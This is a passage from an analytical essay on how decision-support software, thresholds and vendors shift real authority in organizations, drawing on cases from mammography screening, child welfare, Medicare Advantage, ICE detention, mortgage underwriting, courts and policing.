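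If that radiologist is removed, the remaining one may miss a cancer, which then appears before the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a final rate of 1.55 of these "interval cancers" per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new arrangement if it raised the rate by less than 20 percent. They estimated a 12 percent fall, with a plausible range from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise, so the arrangement passed. But ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates the result by presenting the 12 percent fall as established, because chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

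Screening caught 80.5 percent of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the other group, and it correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both. The AI group's percentage of cancers caught was higher mainly because screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. The drop in interval cancers, 0.2 per 1,000, contributed little. Finding more cancers would raise this percentage even if some of them would never have harmed anyone. The European panel considers it unlikely that most of the extra cancers were harmless, because they were mainly small invasive tumors that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

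The MASAI trial is the best evidence that an organization can give most cases less human attention without doing worse. But the women in the AI group got both the new routing and the AI's help with detection, so the trial can't isolate the effect of routing. That help may have made up for some of the missing second readings.

The rule also depends on software that its vendor can change, so installing an update can change which women get a second reader even if the hospital keeps the same rule. In a study of past mammograms, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that screening had found, and a newer version gave it to 93.5 percent. Under MASAI's rule, the share of these cancers with only one reader would have fallen from about 13 to 6.5 percent. Both versions gave the top score to about 45 percent of interval cancers.

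### Needing a supervisor's approval to disagree

An organization can also let every case reach a person but make one decision harder to choose. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate a report of neglect or abuse. Since August 2016, they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on county records about welfare, criminal justice and behavioral health. It predicts whether each child will be placed outside the home and whether someone will report the family again. The worker sees one score from 1 to 20, which is the highest that any child received on either prediction.

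If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the screen shows "mandatory screen-in". The worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves. The worker needs no approval to investigate a family with a low score, so the rule pushes only toward investigation.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, leaving out calls that the law required workers to investigate. Among families whose correctly calculated score would have made investigation "mandatory", the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent. The overall share stayed at about 45 percent, probably because the county was already investigating as many families as it could. The tool therefore shifted investigations from low- and moderate-scoring families to high-scoring ones. The study had no comparison group, but the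 change was sudden and the researchers knew of no other new policy at the time. They could not separate the effect of seeing the score from that of needing approval.

Some of the scores were wrong because a technical fault made database queries return zeros, which could, for instance, drop a parent's history from the calculation. The county later disclosed the fault, and the researchers recalculated the scores. Most errors were small, but some moved a family across the threshold for mandatory investigation.

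Workers often acted as if they knew the correct score. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low, compared with around 30 percent of the others. They and their supervisors also overrode the mandatory label, choosing not to investigate, in 43 percent of the cases that the fault had mislabeled, compared with 34 percent of all cases with that label.

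The results of home visits supported the workers' choices. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15 percent of the rest. Opening a case is also a person's judgment, so it doesn't prove that a child was in danger, but the social workers made that judgment after seeing the home.

This is encouraging evidence about human review, but the fault was unusually easy to catch. Workers heard the call and could look up the same records in the county's system, which still showed a history that had become a zero in the calculation. They may be much worse at noticing when a model draws the wrong conclusion from the right facts. A doctor in the invented-drug experiments, for example, had no record to look up and kept trusting a meaningless label.

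Overrides may also have made decisions fairer. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the tool did not clearly widen or narrow racial gaps in investigations. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a later study of the same tool, which found that relying on the tool's predictions alone would have produced racially biased decisions and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them.

### A prediction that helps set the date of a review

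At American health insurers, only a physician may refuse care as medically unnecessary, a rule that seems to protect patients. The dispute is over how much a prediction affects what happens before the physician decides, and whether it affects the decision itself.

Many older Americans get their public Medicare benefits through private "Medicare Advantage" plans. After a hospital stay, a patient may need weeks in a skilled nursing facility. The insurer can deny prior authorization, refusing to pay before she is admitted, or stop paying once she is there. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, handles both kinds of decision for UnitedHealthcare's plans. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay, based on similar patients.

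UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it, and that they refer a case to one of about 122 physicians, called medical directors, when they can't establish that care is necessary. The company maintains that these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the nH Predict software. But it acknowledges that coordinators use the software to help decide when to review whether a patient should stay, although they make the final choice of date.

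Even on this account, a prediction that the physician never sees can influence when he judges a case. Suppose two patients both need 25 days of care, but the software predicts 16 days for one and 24 for the other. If the coordinator schedules reviews accordingly, the first patient faces a possible denial eight days earlier.

In 2024, the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee published the results of an investigation based on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) includes these denial rates for UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans:

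| Requests for prior authorization | Denied in 2019 | Denied in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All care in facilities after a hospital stay | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |

The investigators established that denials rose steeply while the company was automating parts of its reviews and giving naviHealth a larger role, but not that nH Predict caused the rise. The table covers admission decisions, whereas UnitedHealth Group describes using nH Predict mainly for patients already in a facility. But a company presentation from January 2022 described a coordinator using the software to determine the best placement for a patient still in the hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the investigators that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions.

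Other claims remain allegations. News reports cited by the subcommittee describe performance goals that required staff to stay close to the algorithm's output. A lawyer for one patient said naviHealth refused further coverage on her client's 17th day in a facility, after the software projected 16.6 days. One such match could be a coincidence, and a patient who recovers as predicted may no longer need the care.

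A lawsuit by patients and their families, led by the estate of Gene Lokken, could produce better evidence. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians, although its insurance documents promised decisions by "clinical services staff" and "physicians". In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims but let those based on the contract proceed. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents on whether it designed the software to replace physicians' decisions and on how it evaluated and paid coordinators (*Order*, 2026). The court did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, leaving that question for a later stage.

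UnitedHealth Group denied the allegations again in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on September 4, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota had not yet allowed the case to proceed as a class action. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. That date could slip, since the court has since extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose changes to others.

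The review dates would be the most useful evidence. If patients with similar medical records but different predicted stays got their first review on different days, and denials followed the reviews, then the prediction influenced coverage no matter who signed the denial. Few patients challenge a denial themselves. In 2022, patients appealed fewer than 10 percent of the prior authorizations that Medicare Advantage insurers refused, although insurers reversed most of the refusals they reconsidered.

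### Letting the machine finish the ordinary cases

Some organizations let software complete a case alone unless the case falls outside set limits. AI agents' approval prompts work this way, and insurers have approved requests this way for years. In 2021, a UnitedHealthcare committee considered a model that sorted requests for medical procedures into those it could "auto approve" and those it would hold for staff. Senate investigators found that the sorting took account of how often the company denied a service, the potential for fraud or waste, and how much staff time an automatic approval would save. The limits therefore reflected the company's costs as well as the risk of a wrong decision.

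In testing, staff handled cases faster and denied more of them. The company said this was because the model had found evidence against the request that the original reviewers had missed. That is possible, and people still made the denials. But the committee knew that denials had risen when it tentatively approved the model, and it agreed to consider later whether to send more kinds of cases to staff. CVS tested a model designed to approve as many hospital and facility admissions as possible and found that it approved too many requests that the company thought should be denied.

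A rule like this also makes reviewers' decisions harder to interpret. Suppose staff see 1,000 requests and deny 80, or 8 percent. The insurer then lets software approve 600 of them, including 10 that staff would have denied. Staff now see 400 requests and deny 70, or 17.5 percent. They look more than twice as strict, although their standards haven't changed and the insurer is denying fewer requests overall. Anyone comparing reviewers before and after such a change has to include the cases the software approved.

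Mortgage regulators have changed this kind of limit without giving anyone a new model. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures home loans, many of them for people with weak credit. From 2013, it required a human underwriter to assess applicants with a credit score under 620 and debt payments above 43 percent of their income, even if its software had accepted them. In 2016, the FHA dropped that requirement, so lenders could rely on the software's acceptance for these high-risk borrowers. In 2019, it changed the software's rules to send more risky loans back to human underwriters. Throughout, lenders could still refuse applicants, as other mortgage lenders' "overlays" (their own stricter requirements) show, but the FHA decided when a person had to examine the file.

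Utah has gone further by letting AI complete a medical decision. In January 2026, the state announced an agreement with the company Doctronic to let an AI system renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The agreement covered about 190 common drugs and excluded others, such as pain medication and ADHD drugs. Physicians had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could renew that class on its own. The system also had to refer cases to a physician when it was uncertain.

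A review of 250 renewals can reveal common errors but is too small to rule out rare ones. Even if physicians found no serious mistakes, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2 percent. The referral rule doesn't solve this problem, because the system can make mistakes in cases it rates as certain. For example, a renewal would look routine if the patient didn't mention a new symptom. Checking a random sample of completed renewals would catch some of these cases, but checking only those rated as uncertain would miss them.

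### What a reviewer needs

A person who receives a case needs enough time to review it. In 2019, CVS projected that requests for certain procedures would rise by 16 percent in the division that handled its Medicare Advantage members, while the clinical team reviewing the requests would shrink by 9 percent, from 242 people to 220. Each reviewer would therefore have 28 percent more requests, before subtracting any that software approved alone. At UnitedHealthcare, a tool that pointed reviewers to the main evidence in a file cut the time per request by six to ten minutes. The tool may simply have spared reviewers a search through the records, or it may have kept them from finding something it had not highlighted. The insurer could find out by having other clinicians review a sample of the same files without the tool.

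Reviewers also need information that the machine lacks or has got wrong. Allegheny's workers had the caller's account and the original records, but their screen showed the score without the facts behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that showing those facts might have exposed the fault, or might have discouraged workers from opening the original records, which had the correct facts. At CVS, reviewers could see predictive tools' recommendations in a case's notes, though the company said it did not direct reviewers to read them. A reviewer who starts from the machine's conclusion and has no other source will struggle to correct it.

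The third requirement, skill, may weaken as people use AI tools. Allegheny's workers had learned to screen calls before the tool was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would catch as many errors. MASAI's radiologists still read every scan, but they share 44 percent fewer readings, so each may get less practice.

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen during the procedure, and *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, counts colonoscopy among the areas with the strongest evidence that AI helps. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues examined how doctors who had got used to such a system performed without it. In 1,443 colonoscopies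 done without AI at four Polish centers, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the centers introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent in the three months after.

A fall of 6 percentage points is large for experienced doctors and unlikely to be due to chance. But the study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have caused it. Venet Osmani, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the centers' total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, nearly doubled after they introduced AI. Tired or hurried doctors would also find fewer adenomas. Others objected that three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures.

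The doctors may instead have kept their skill but changed their habits, for example by searching less actively and waiting for the system to mark a growth. Their patients would be no better off, but regular sessions without AI might restore the habit of searching within days, while doctors who had lost the ability to recognize adenomas would need retraining. To distinguish lost skill from changed habits, centers could introduce AI at randomly chosen times, keep the number of procedures steady and test the same doctors on recorded examinations before and after.

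## Finding who wrote the recommendation and set the threshold

Even a reviewer with enough time, information and skill works from a recommendation that someone else designed. The designer chose what to predict, where to put the threshold and which actions the software can recommend. Any of these choices can change thousands of outcomes without altering the formal authority of the people who sign the decisions.

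### Moving a threshold from 30 to 25

A hypothetical rental company receives 10,000 applications a year. Its software estimates each applicant's chance of falling behind on rent and recommends declining anyone at 30 percent or above. Under the staff handbook, rental agents must follow the recommendation unless they have a good reason not to. They override 10 percent of the recommendations to decline and never turn away anyone the software would accept. Then an analyst at head office lowers the threshold to 25 percent, so the software also recommends declining the 600 applicants a year who score at least 25 but less than 30.

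| | Threshold of 30 | Threshold of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| "Decline" recommendations | 2,000 | 2,600 |
| Overrides (10%) | 200 | 260 |
| Applicants turned away | 1,800 | 2,340 |

The company now turns away 540 more people a year, even though the handbook, the agents' powers and the 10 percent override rate haven't changed. The agents could have cancelled the effect by accepting all 600 applicants. The analyst's real authority therefore depends on whether agents notice that "decline" now covers safer applicants, and whether they adjust.

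Any threshold implies a judgment about how many good tenants are worth losing to avoid one bad one, and the new threshold changes that number too. At 30, the number is 2.3, because about 70 of every 100 applicants with that score would have paid on time (70 ÷ 30). At 25, it is three (75 ÷ 25).

The analyst could have produced a similar result without changing the threshold. If the analyst has the model predict rent that is five days late instead of 60, everyone's score rises and more people cross the threshold. Or if the analyst removes a third recommendation, "accept with a guarantor", and the software shows "decline" instead, agents will probably reject some people they used to accept with a guarantor.

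To find who wrote the recommendation and set the threshold, an investigator would need a record of each version of the software, with the date of every change and the name of whoever approved it. Override logs don't contain this information. With that record, she could run the old and new versions on the same applications and count the recommendations that differ. She could also compare decisions made just before and just after the change to see how many outcomes changed with the recommendations.

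### The detention tool that stopped recommending release

The best-documented case comes from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains people the government wants to deport. Since 2012, ICE has used software called the Risk Classification Assessment to score people for flight risk and danger to the public. An officer decides whether to detain or release the person, and a supervisor can overrule the officer. The software could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor until June 5, 2017, when ICE removed the option to recommend release.

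Hausman (2025) found in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* that actual releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent. At the same time, ICE cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, so the tool began recommending detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

Hausman's method relies on the change happening overnight. A gradual trend, such as officers getting stricter under the new administration that took office in January, would not make releases drop suddenly on June 5. The comparison would mislead only if something else that affected releases had changed at almost the same time.

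Removing the release recommendation had this effect, even though officers had overridden it well over half the time, because they virtually never overrode a recommendation to detain. Suppose the tool recommends release in 10 of 100 cases and officers agree in four. If the tool instead recommends detention in those ten cases, nearly all of the four releases disappear. Officers' overrides had limited how much the tool could increase releases, but they barely limited how much it could increase detention.

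After the change, officers released people against the tool's advice only slightly more often. Hausman reports that supervisors then became more likely to overrule those releases, undoing some of the officers' corrections. An agency that tracked its overall override rate might have concluded that officers now agreed more with the software, because the change had removed the recommendation they rejected most often.

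Judges in the bail and sentencing studies behaved differently from ICE officers. Hausman knows of no court where judges almost never override a tool's recommendation to detain. He suggests that ICE officers follow their tool so closely because they answer to supervisors, whereas judges are independent. The same change to a tool could therefore have much less effect in a court.

It is unclear exactly which part of the update reduced releases. ICE also changed the flight-risk scores, and Hausman, unlike Albright in Kentucky, could not separate their effect from that of the recommendations. The drop in referrals may also have contributed, because supervisors could previously consider those cases without a recommendation to detain. However, the people who controlled the software made all of these changes, so they reduced releases regardless of which change mattered most. The data contain no demographic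 information, so Hausman could not check whether the update affected some nationalities or racial groups more than others.

### Nineteen versions in five years

The 2017 update came after years of smaller ones. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, examined 1.4 million ICE cases from 2012 to 2016, when the agency used 19 versions of the tool. Many versions differed little, but the larger revisions show several groups competing to control the recommendation.

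The Obama administration introduced the tool partly to nudge officers toward detaining fewer people. Officers could disagree in writing, which Koulish and Calvo call "dissent". Under an early version, they dissented in about 33 percent of cases that the tool rated a low security risk and 18 to 20 percent of those it rated high.

In January 2014, headquarters told its field offices that it was changing the scoring. One aim was a "decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override RCA recommendations". The new version gave more weight to criminal records, so fewer people received a low security score. Officers and supervisors had no formal authority over the scoring, but their frequent objections led the agency to rewrite it.

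In February 2015, ICE changed what the scores measured. Flight risk had depended on signs that a person would stay in contact with the authorities, such as a stable home and community ties. ICE replaced nearly all of these with facts such as a recent arrival, a recent deportation order or visa abuse. Those facts identified the people the administration most wanted to deport, who were not necessarily the most likely to disappear. Koulish and Calvo argue that the tool could no longer measure true risk. An officer who trusted a "high flight risk" rating would have been following the administration's enforcement priorities, perhaps without realizing it.

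The 2015 revision was harsher in some respects, but it stopped counting minor traffic offenses, such as driving without a license, which is common among immigrants in states that require proof of legal status to get one. Under the old scoring, two traffic offenses within five years, even minor ones, were enough to make someone a medium risk to public safety.

By 2016, officers dissented from 18 to 20 percent of low-risk ratings and under 2 percent of high-risk ratings. The organization had moved the algorithm closer to what its staff already did, so, as with Alibaba's packers, these rates don't show growing deference. Dissent fell from 30 percent to a little over 15 during a year in which ICE used a single version of the tool, so some officers probably got used to it as well.

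Dissent also rose while the software stayed the same, from about 4 percent to almost 14 percent as the 2016 presidential election approached. On September 26, the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump, who had promised tougher enforcement. Officers dissented from about 26 percent of low-risk ratings in the surrounding weeks, but from 43.5 percent the day after the endorsement and 53.1 percent the day after that.

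Those two days are weak evidence on their own, since there were only about 115 low-risk ratings a day. Using a statistical model, Koulish and Calvo estimate that the endorsement had a much smaller effect, about 4.6 percentage points, which is barely distinguishable from chance. The longer rise before the election is more convincing, and it suggests that an override rate can reflect officers' politics as well as their opinion of the recommendations.

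A later article, *Punishing with Impunity*, found that the tool recommended release or bond for fewer and fewer categories of people. The 2017 change therefore completed a shift that had begun under an administration with the opposite aim. Officers' objections, the White House's priorities and a new leadership's preference for detention had each led to changes in the software.

### Mortgage rules that lenders could not read

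ICE's own staff changed the tool the agency used. When a vendor supplies the software, one revision can change decisions at hundreds of organizations, perhaps without any of them knowing the rule.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from American lenders if the loans meet their standards. In the mid-1990s, both companies released software that told lenders whether a loan qualified. *Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) uses a difference between the two systems. Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter at first applied the company's existing public rules, while Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector applied new, secret rules that the company had developed from statistics on past loans.

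Both groups of early users automated at about the same time, so comparing them separates the effect of new rules from the effect of automation. Lenders mostly picked the system of the company they already sold loans to, which makes it less likely that they chose Loan Prospector because they planned to take more risk.

Under the old manual guidelines, a borrower's debt payments usually had to stay below 36 percent of income, though underwriters had some discretion. Loan Prospector reportedly accepted borrowers with payments of up to 72 percent of income, at first only if they had offsetting strengths such as good credit or a large down payment. After lenders adopted it, the share of their loans that exceeded 2.5 times the borrower's income rose by about 17 percent relative to early Desktop Underwriter users lending in the same zip code and year. The increase was not limited to poorer borrowers.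 Automation itself had a much smaller effect, shortening the time from application to closing by about two days.

If Loan Prospector returned "caution" instead of "accept", a human underwriter could still examine the application and approve it. But a loan officer who saw "accept" for a borrower with heavy debts could not look up why or how close the decision had been. Freddie Mac's analysts had relaxed a limit that lenders across the country used, and lenders learned how far mainly by submitting applications.

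The new rules also seem to have affected house prices. In zip codes where Loan Prospector's early users had a market share 4.4 percentage points higher, prices had risen by an extra 1.8 percent by 1996 and 3.9 percent by 2000. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan think the early increases led buyers to expect further ones, which pushed prices up more.

Shared software also made local markets move together. Two lenders in distant counties might once have had different standards and changed them at different times. If both use Loan Prospector, their standards become more alike, and a revision reaches both at once. For each pair of counties, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan measured how similar the lenders became when those using the same system were counted as one group. They found that lending and house prices in different counties became more closely correlated as lenders adopted the systems. A mistake in a shared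 rule could loosen or tighten credit in many places at once, rather than mostly hurting one lender as a credit committee's mistake would.

The evidence on lending is stronger than the evidence on prices. The lending analysis compares loans from the same zip code, so a local housing boom can't easily explain the difference. The price analysis relies on the assumption that areas with many Loan Prospector users would otherwise have grown like the rest. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found no difference in price trends before adoption, which supports this assumption. However, Foote, Loewenstein and Willen concluded in 2019 that underwriting technology had not affected house prices. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan attribute the disagreement to their use of differences between individual lenders, which the earlier work did not have.

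The two companies also influence loans they don't buy. Some lenders ran every application through the software, including those for loans they meant to keep, because "accept" was a sign of a sound loan. In 2023, lenders used one of the two systems for around two-thirds of new American mortgages.

### How courts have treated scores and vendors

A law that regulates only the person who signs off on a decision may not reach whoever determined the outcome. Courts in Europe and the United States have had to decide whether a company that supplies a score or a screening tool can avoid responsibility because its customer makes the final decision.

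The European case began when a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how it had scored her, SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of the method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

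The CJEU also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, because it had not made a decision. The bank might have to explain, but it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so the applicant could not get an explanation from either. Treating the score as a decision closes this gap. It also makes automated scoring of this kind unlawful unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards.

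The court looked beyond formal authority to real authority, but its evidence showed only that banks' decisions matched SCHUFA's scores, not that the scores influenced them. The banks might have refused the same people after reading their payment records. That difference may not matter much to someone seeking an explanation, but it would matter to a researcher who wanted to cite the case as proof that SCHUFA's scores determine lending.

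Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks. The same score might therefore count as a decision when one lender uses it and not when another does. New York City's hiring law has a similar weakness, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it heavily enough.

The judgment at first changed little in Germany (Bergmann, 2026, *SCHUFA-Score*). Then, on October 21, 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on four people's demands for more information about their scores. It set aside the earlier judgments and sent the cases back to Dresden to be reheard (ntv, 2026, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*). People can demand fuller details under certain conditions, mainly that a company relied heavily on the score in its decision (Nicolas, 2026, *SCHUFA-Urteil*). The court also specified what people requesting these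 details must set out (Schebitz, 2026, *SCHUFA-Auskunft*). This requirement could be a serious obstacle, since a rejected applicant rarely knows how the company used the score.

The rulings attracted little attention because SCHUFA is already replacing the scoring model at issue. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts"), warns against dismissing them as outdated, because she thinks they set a dangerous course.

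The American case concerns Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

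Workday replied that a software vendor is not an employer. But federal discrimination law also covers an employer's agents, and in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case proceed on that basis. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that employers had allegedly delegated to Workday a traditional part of hiring, which is rejecting candidates or moving them forward. In her view, it made no difference whether software or a person did this.

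Lin contrasted this with an employer that sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40. The software's maker would not be the employer's agent, because the software takes no part in choosing whom to hire. She also raised a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using it don't know, so they haven't intentionally discriminated, and if the vendor can't be liable as their agent, it appears that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

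At that stage, Lin had to assume that Mobley's factual claims were true, so the order does not establish that Workday's software rejected him or anyone else. She dismissed his claims that Workday had discriminated on purpose and that it was an employment agency. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 she again refused to dismiss claims against the company.

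On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to stop the applicants from suing as a group. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them. If so, the people who set up the software at each employer may have more authority over screening than Workday does, and that authority could vary from one job to the next. A hearing is due on March 9, 2027.

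Bot Mutiny also reports Workday's argument that the applicants' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence about the feature's influence because the statements don't come from a random sample of applicants. People who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly describe rejections, whichever employer they applied to. A better test would compare outcomes for everyone who applied to each employer before and after it switched the feature on.

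### Whether this is ordinary delegation

Managers have always set policy for the people below them, with or without software. ICE's leaders were entitled to favor detention and could have told officers to do so in a memo. Hausman cites research on the New York City police, who made fewer street stops once the department required more paperwork for each one. Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's guidelines were already an industry standard when underwriters applied them by hand. On this view, a threshold is just another instruction, and whoever sets it has the same authority that rule-makers have always had.

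The evidence from ICE and the mortgage market supports the objection that authority moved to people who design and approve software, not to software with aims of its own. This fits the weakest version of the claim that organizational agency is drifting toward AI. The objection is less convincing if it also means that nothing important changes when managers act through a recommendation. A threshold can differ from a memo in how easily people notice it, how fast it takes effect and who can undo it.

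Officers can object to a memo that orders them to release fewer people because its purpose is explicit. In 2012, some ICE officers sued the Obama administration over written enforcement priorities that they considered unlawful. A change in scoring is harder to challenge because it can look like a finding about the person in front of the officer. Hausman calls the 2017 update a "nontransparent" policy change. Freddie Mac similarly adopted a secret formula in place of guidelines that any lender could read.

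Organizations choose whether to keep their software secret, however, as Virginia's open scoring sheet shows. ICE told its field offices about the 2014 revision and gave them a guide to the 2015 scoring. Software also leaves records that let outsiders reconstruct a change later. Koulish and Calvo obtained their 1.4 million cases through a freedom of information request, and Hausman could date a policy change to a single day. Researchers would find it much harder to date a shift in what supervisors tell officers in conversation.

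An update can also take effect faster than an instruction. Officers have to read, understand and be willing to apply a memo, and there is evidence that the ICE union discouraged its members from attending training on the 2011 enforcement memos. The 2017 update changed the recommendations in every office at once. But a rule change by a system's owner takes effect this quickly only once the organization relies on the system, and adoption can be slow. In early 1997, two years after the mortgage systems' public release, lenders were using them for less than a quarter of eligible loans. Staff who dislike new recommendations can also limit their effect, as ICE's officers did with the lenient versions.

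The rental company's analyst could change the threshold from 25 back to 30 in a minute, but someone would first have to notice the effect and connect it to the change, and staff may have adapted by then. Restoring an old threshold also wouldn't undo the weeks people had spent in detention or the mortgages households had taken out at inflated prices.

Who controls the setting also matters. ICE's leaders could have restored the release recommendation whenever they wanted. A lender that disliked a revision of Loan Prospector had fewer options. It could add stricter rules of its own, but to be more lenient and still sell the loan to Freddie Mac, it had to persuade an underwriter to approve the application under the manual rules. Freddie Mac would not accept an approval from Fannie Mae's system, so switching meant selling to a different buyer and paying for new software and training. Many lenders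 found it too expensive to use both systems.

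## Observing who gains and loses influence inside the organization

A recommendation system can give influence to its designers and vendors, but it can also move authority up to headquarters, down to front-line staff, or sideways to the specialists who prepare and explain its output. This shift may not appear on the organization chart, because job titles and reporting lines often stay the same. Researchers have looked for it by spending months or years inside one organization, or by comparing thousands of organizations through surveys.

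### Police staff who replaced the predictions

Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva (2022), in *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, describe a sideways shift in influence at a police station in a large Dutch city. One of the researchers spent 565 hours there between 2016 and 2019. The national police had built the Crime Anticipation System, software that predicted a week ahead where and when crimes such as burglary and car theft were most likely. It used 47 facts about each small square of the map, such as the average house price and the time since the last burglary. Police managers were supposed to use the predictions when deciding where to send officers.

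The managers never really looked at the map. They left it to intelligence officers, low-status back-office staff who had previously searched police databases on request. At first, the officers sent every prediction to the managers. To compile the weekly list, they had to select a time slot from a menu 168 times and type out each prediction that appeared. The managers found the lists too long and too vague to act on.

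The intelligence officers then tried to find out what the predictions were based on. The data scientists showed them the list of variables, but not which ones had produced a particular prediction. When an intelligence officer reported that the system predicted car burglaries in areas closed to cars, a data scientist insisted that there was parking there. The intelligence officers learned more from the police. They went over printed predictions with patrol officers, and managers told them to keep the advice short and name possible suspects. They cut the list from an average of 28 time slots to five, and from 56 locations to two. An intelligence officer who removes 54 of 56 locations has screening authority, much like software that rejects most job applicants before a manager sees them.

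Managers liked the shorter lists and gave the intelligence officers about 20 minutes at the start of their regular meetings. Burglaries in the area fell by 47 percent in a year, and the managers gave the algorithm much of the credit. Waardenburg and colleagues point out that the fall could have had other causes, such as criminals switching to cybercrime.

Eventually, the intelligence officers largely stopped relying on the algorithm. They had the local IT desk build an Excel tool that sorted past police reports but made no predictions. They used it to decide where the problems were, and sometimes compared their conclusions with the algorithm's predictions afterwards. They presented their advice on a single slide without naming its source, and their department head told them not to bother the managers with how they had reached it. The managers usually allocated police officers as the slide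 advised, without noticing that the intelligence officers had replaced the algorithm's predictions with their own judgment.

The managers kept formal authority over patrols but lost real authority to the intelligence officers, as Aghion and Tirole's model describes, by approving proposals from people who knew more. Patrol officers lost some discretion too. One said that a prediction used to be little more than a hint to drive around an area, but officers now had to report at the end of a shift that they had been there.

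After adopting the system, the station depended more on its members' judgment than it had before, although on different members. An analyst who compared the slides with the patrols might have concluded that an algorithm was directing the police, because the two matched closely. Nobody tested whether the intelligence officers chose better locations than the algorithm did. The station was probably not unique, since intelligence officers from other stations also stressed the need to replace the algorithm's predictions when they met.

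### A retailer whose departments got in the algorithm's way

*The Algorithm and the Org Chart* reports a ten-month study of a large online clothing retailer and a return visit a year later. The first author worked there as an unpaid program manager. The retailer's merchandising department of about 200 people decided which clothes to stock. Planning managers divided the season's purchases among teams and then among buyers. In a typical case, they might split 500,000 items equally among five teams, then split the men's team's 100,000 among its five buyers, giving each 20,000. Each buyer also got targets for revenue, profit margin and "keep rate", the share of customers who bought an item after being sent it.

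Data scientists built a tool for individual buyers. Each buyer entered the number of items she had to buy, the measure she wanted to maximize and any constraints, such as a minimum share of red clothes. Within seconds, the tool recommended styles and quantities and projected the results. Buyers and planners had previously spent weeks on these calculations in spreadsheets. The data scientists suggested that buyers enter their constraints and see how the projections changed, rather than arguing about whether the constraints made sense. Buyers found that some of their intuitive rules made the projected results worse. The researchers saw little resistance, which they attribute partly to buyers still controlling their own decisions.

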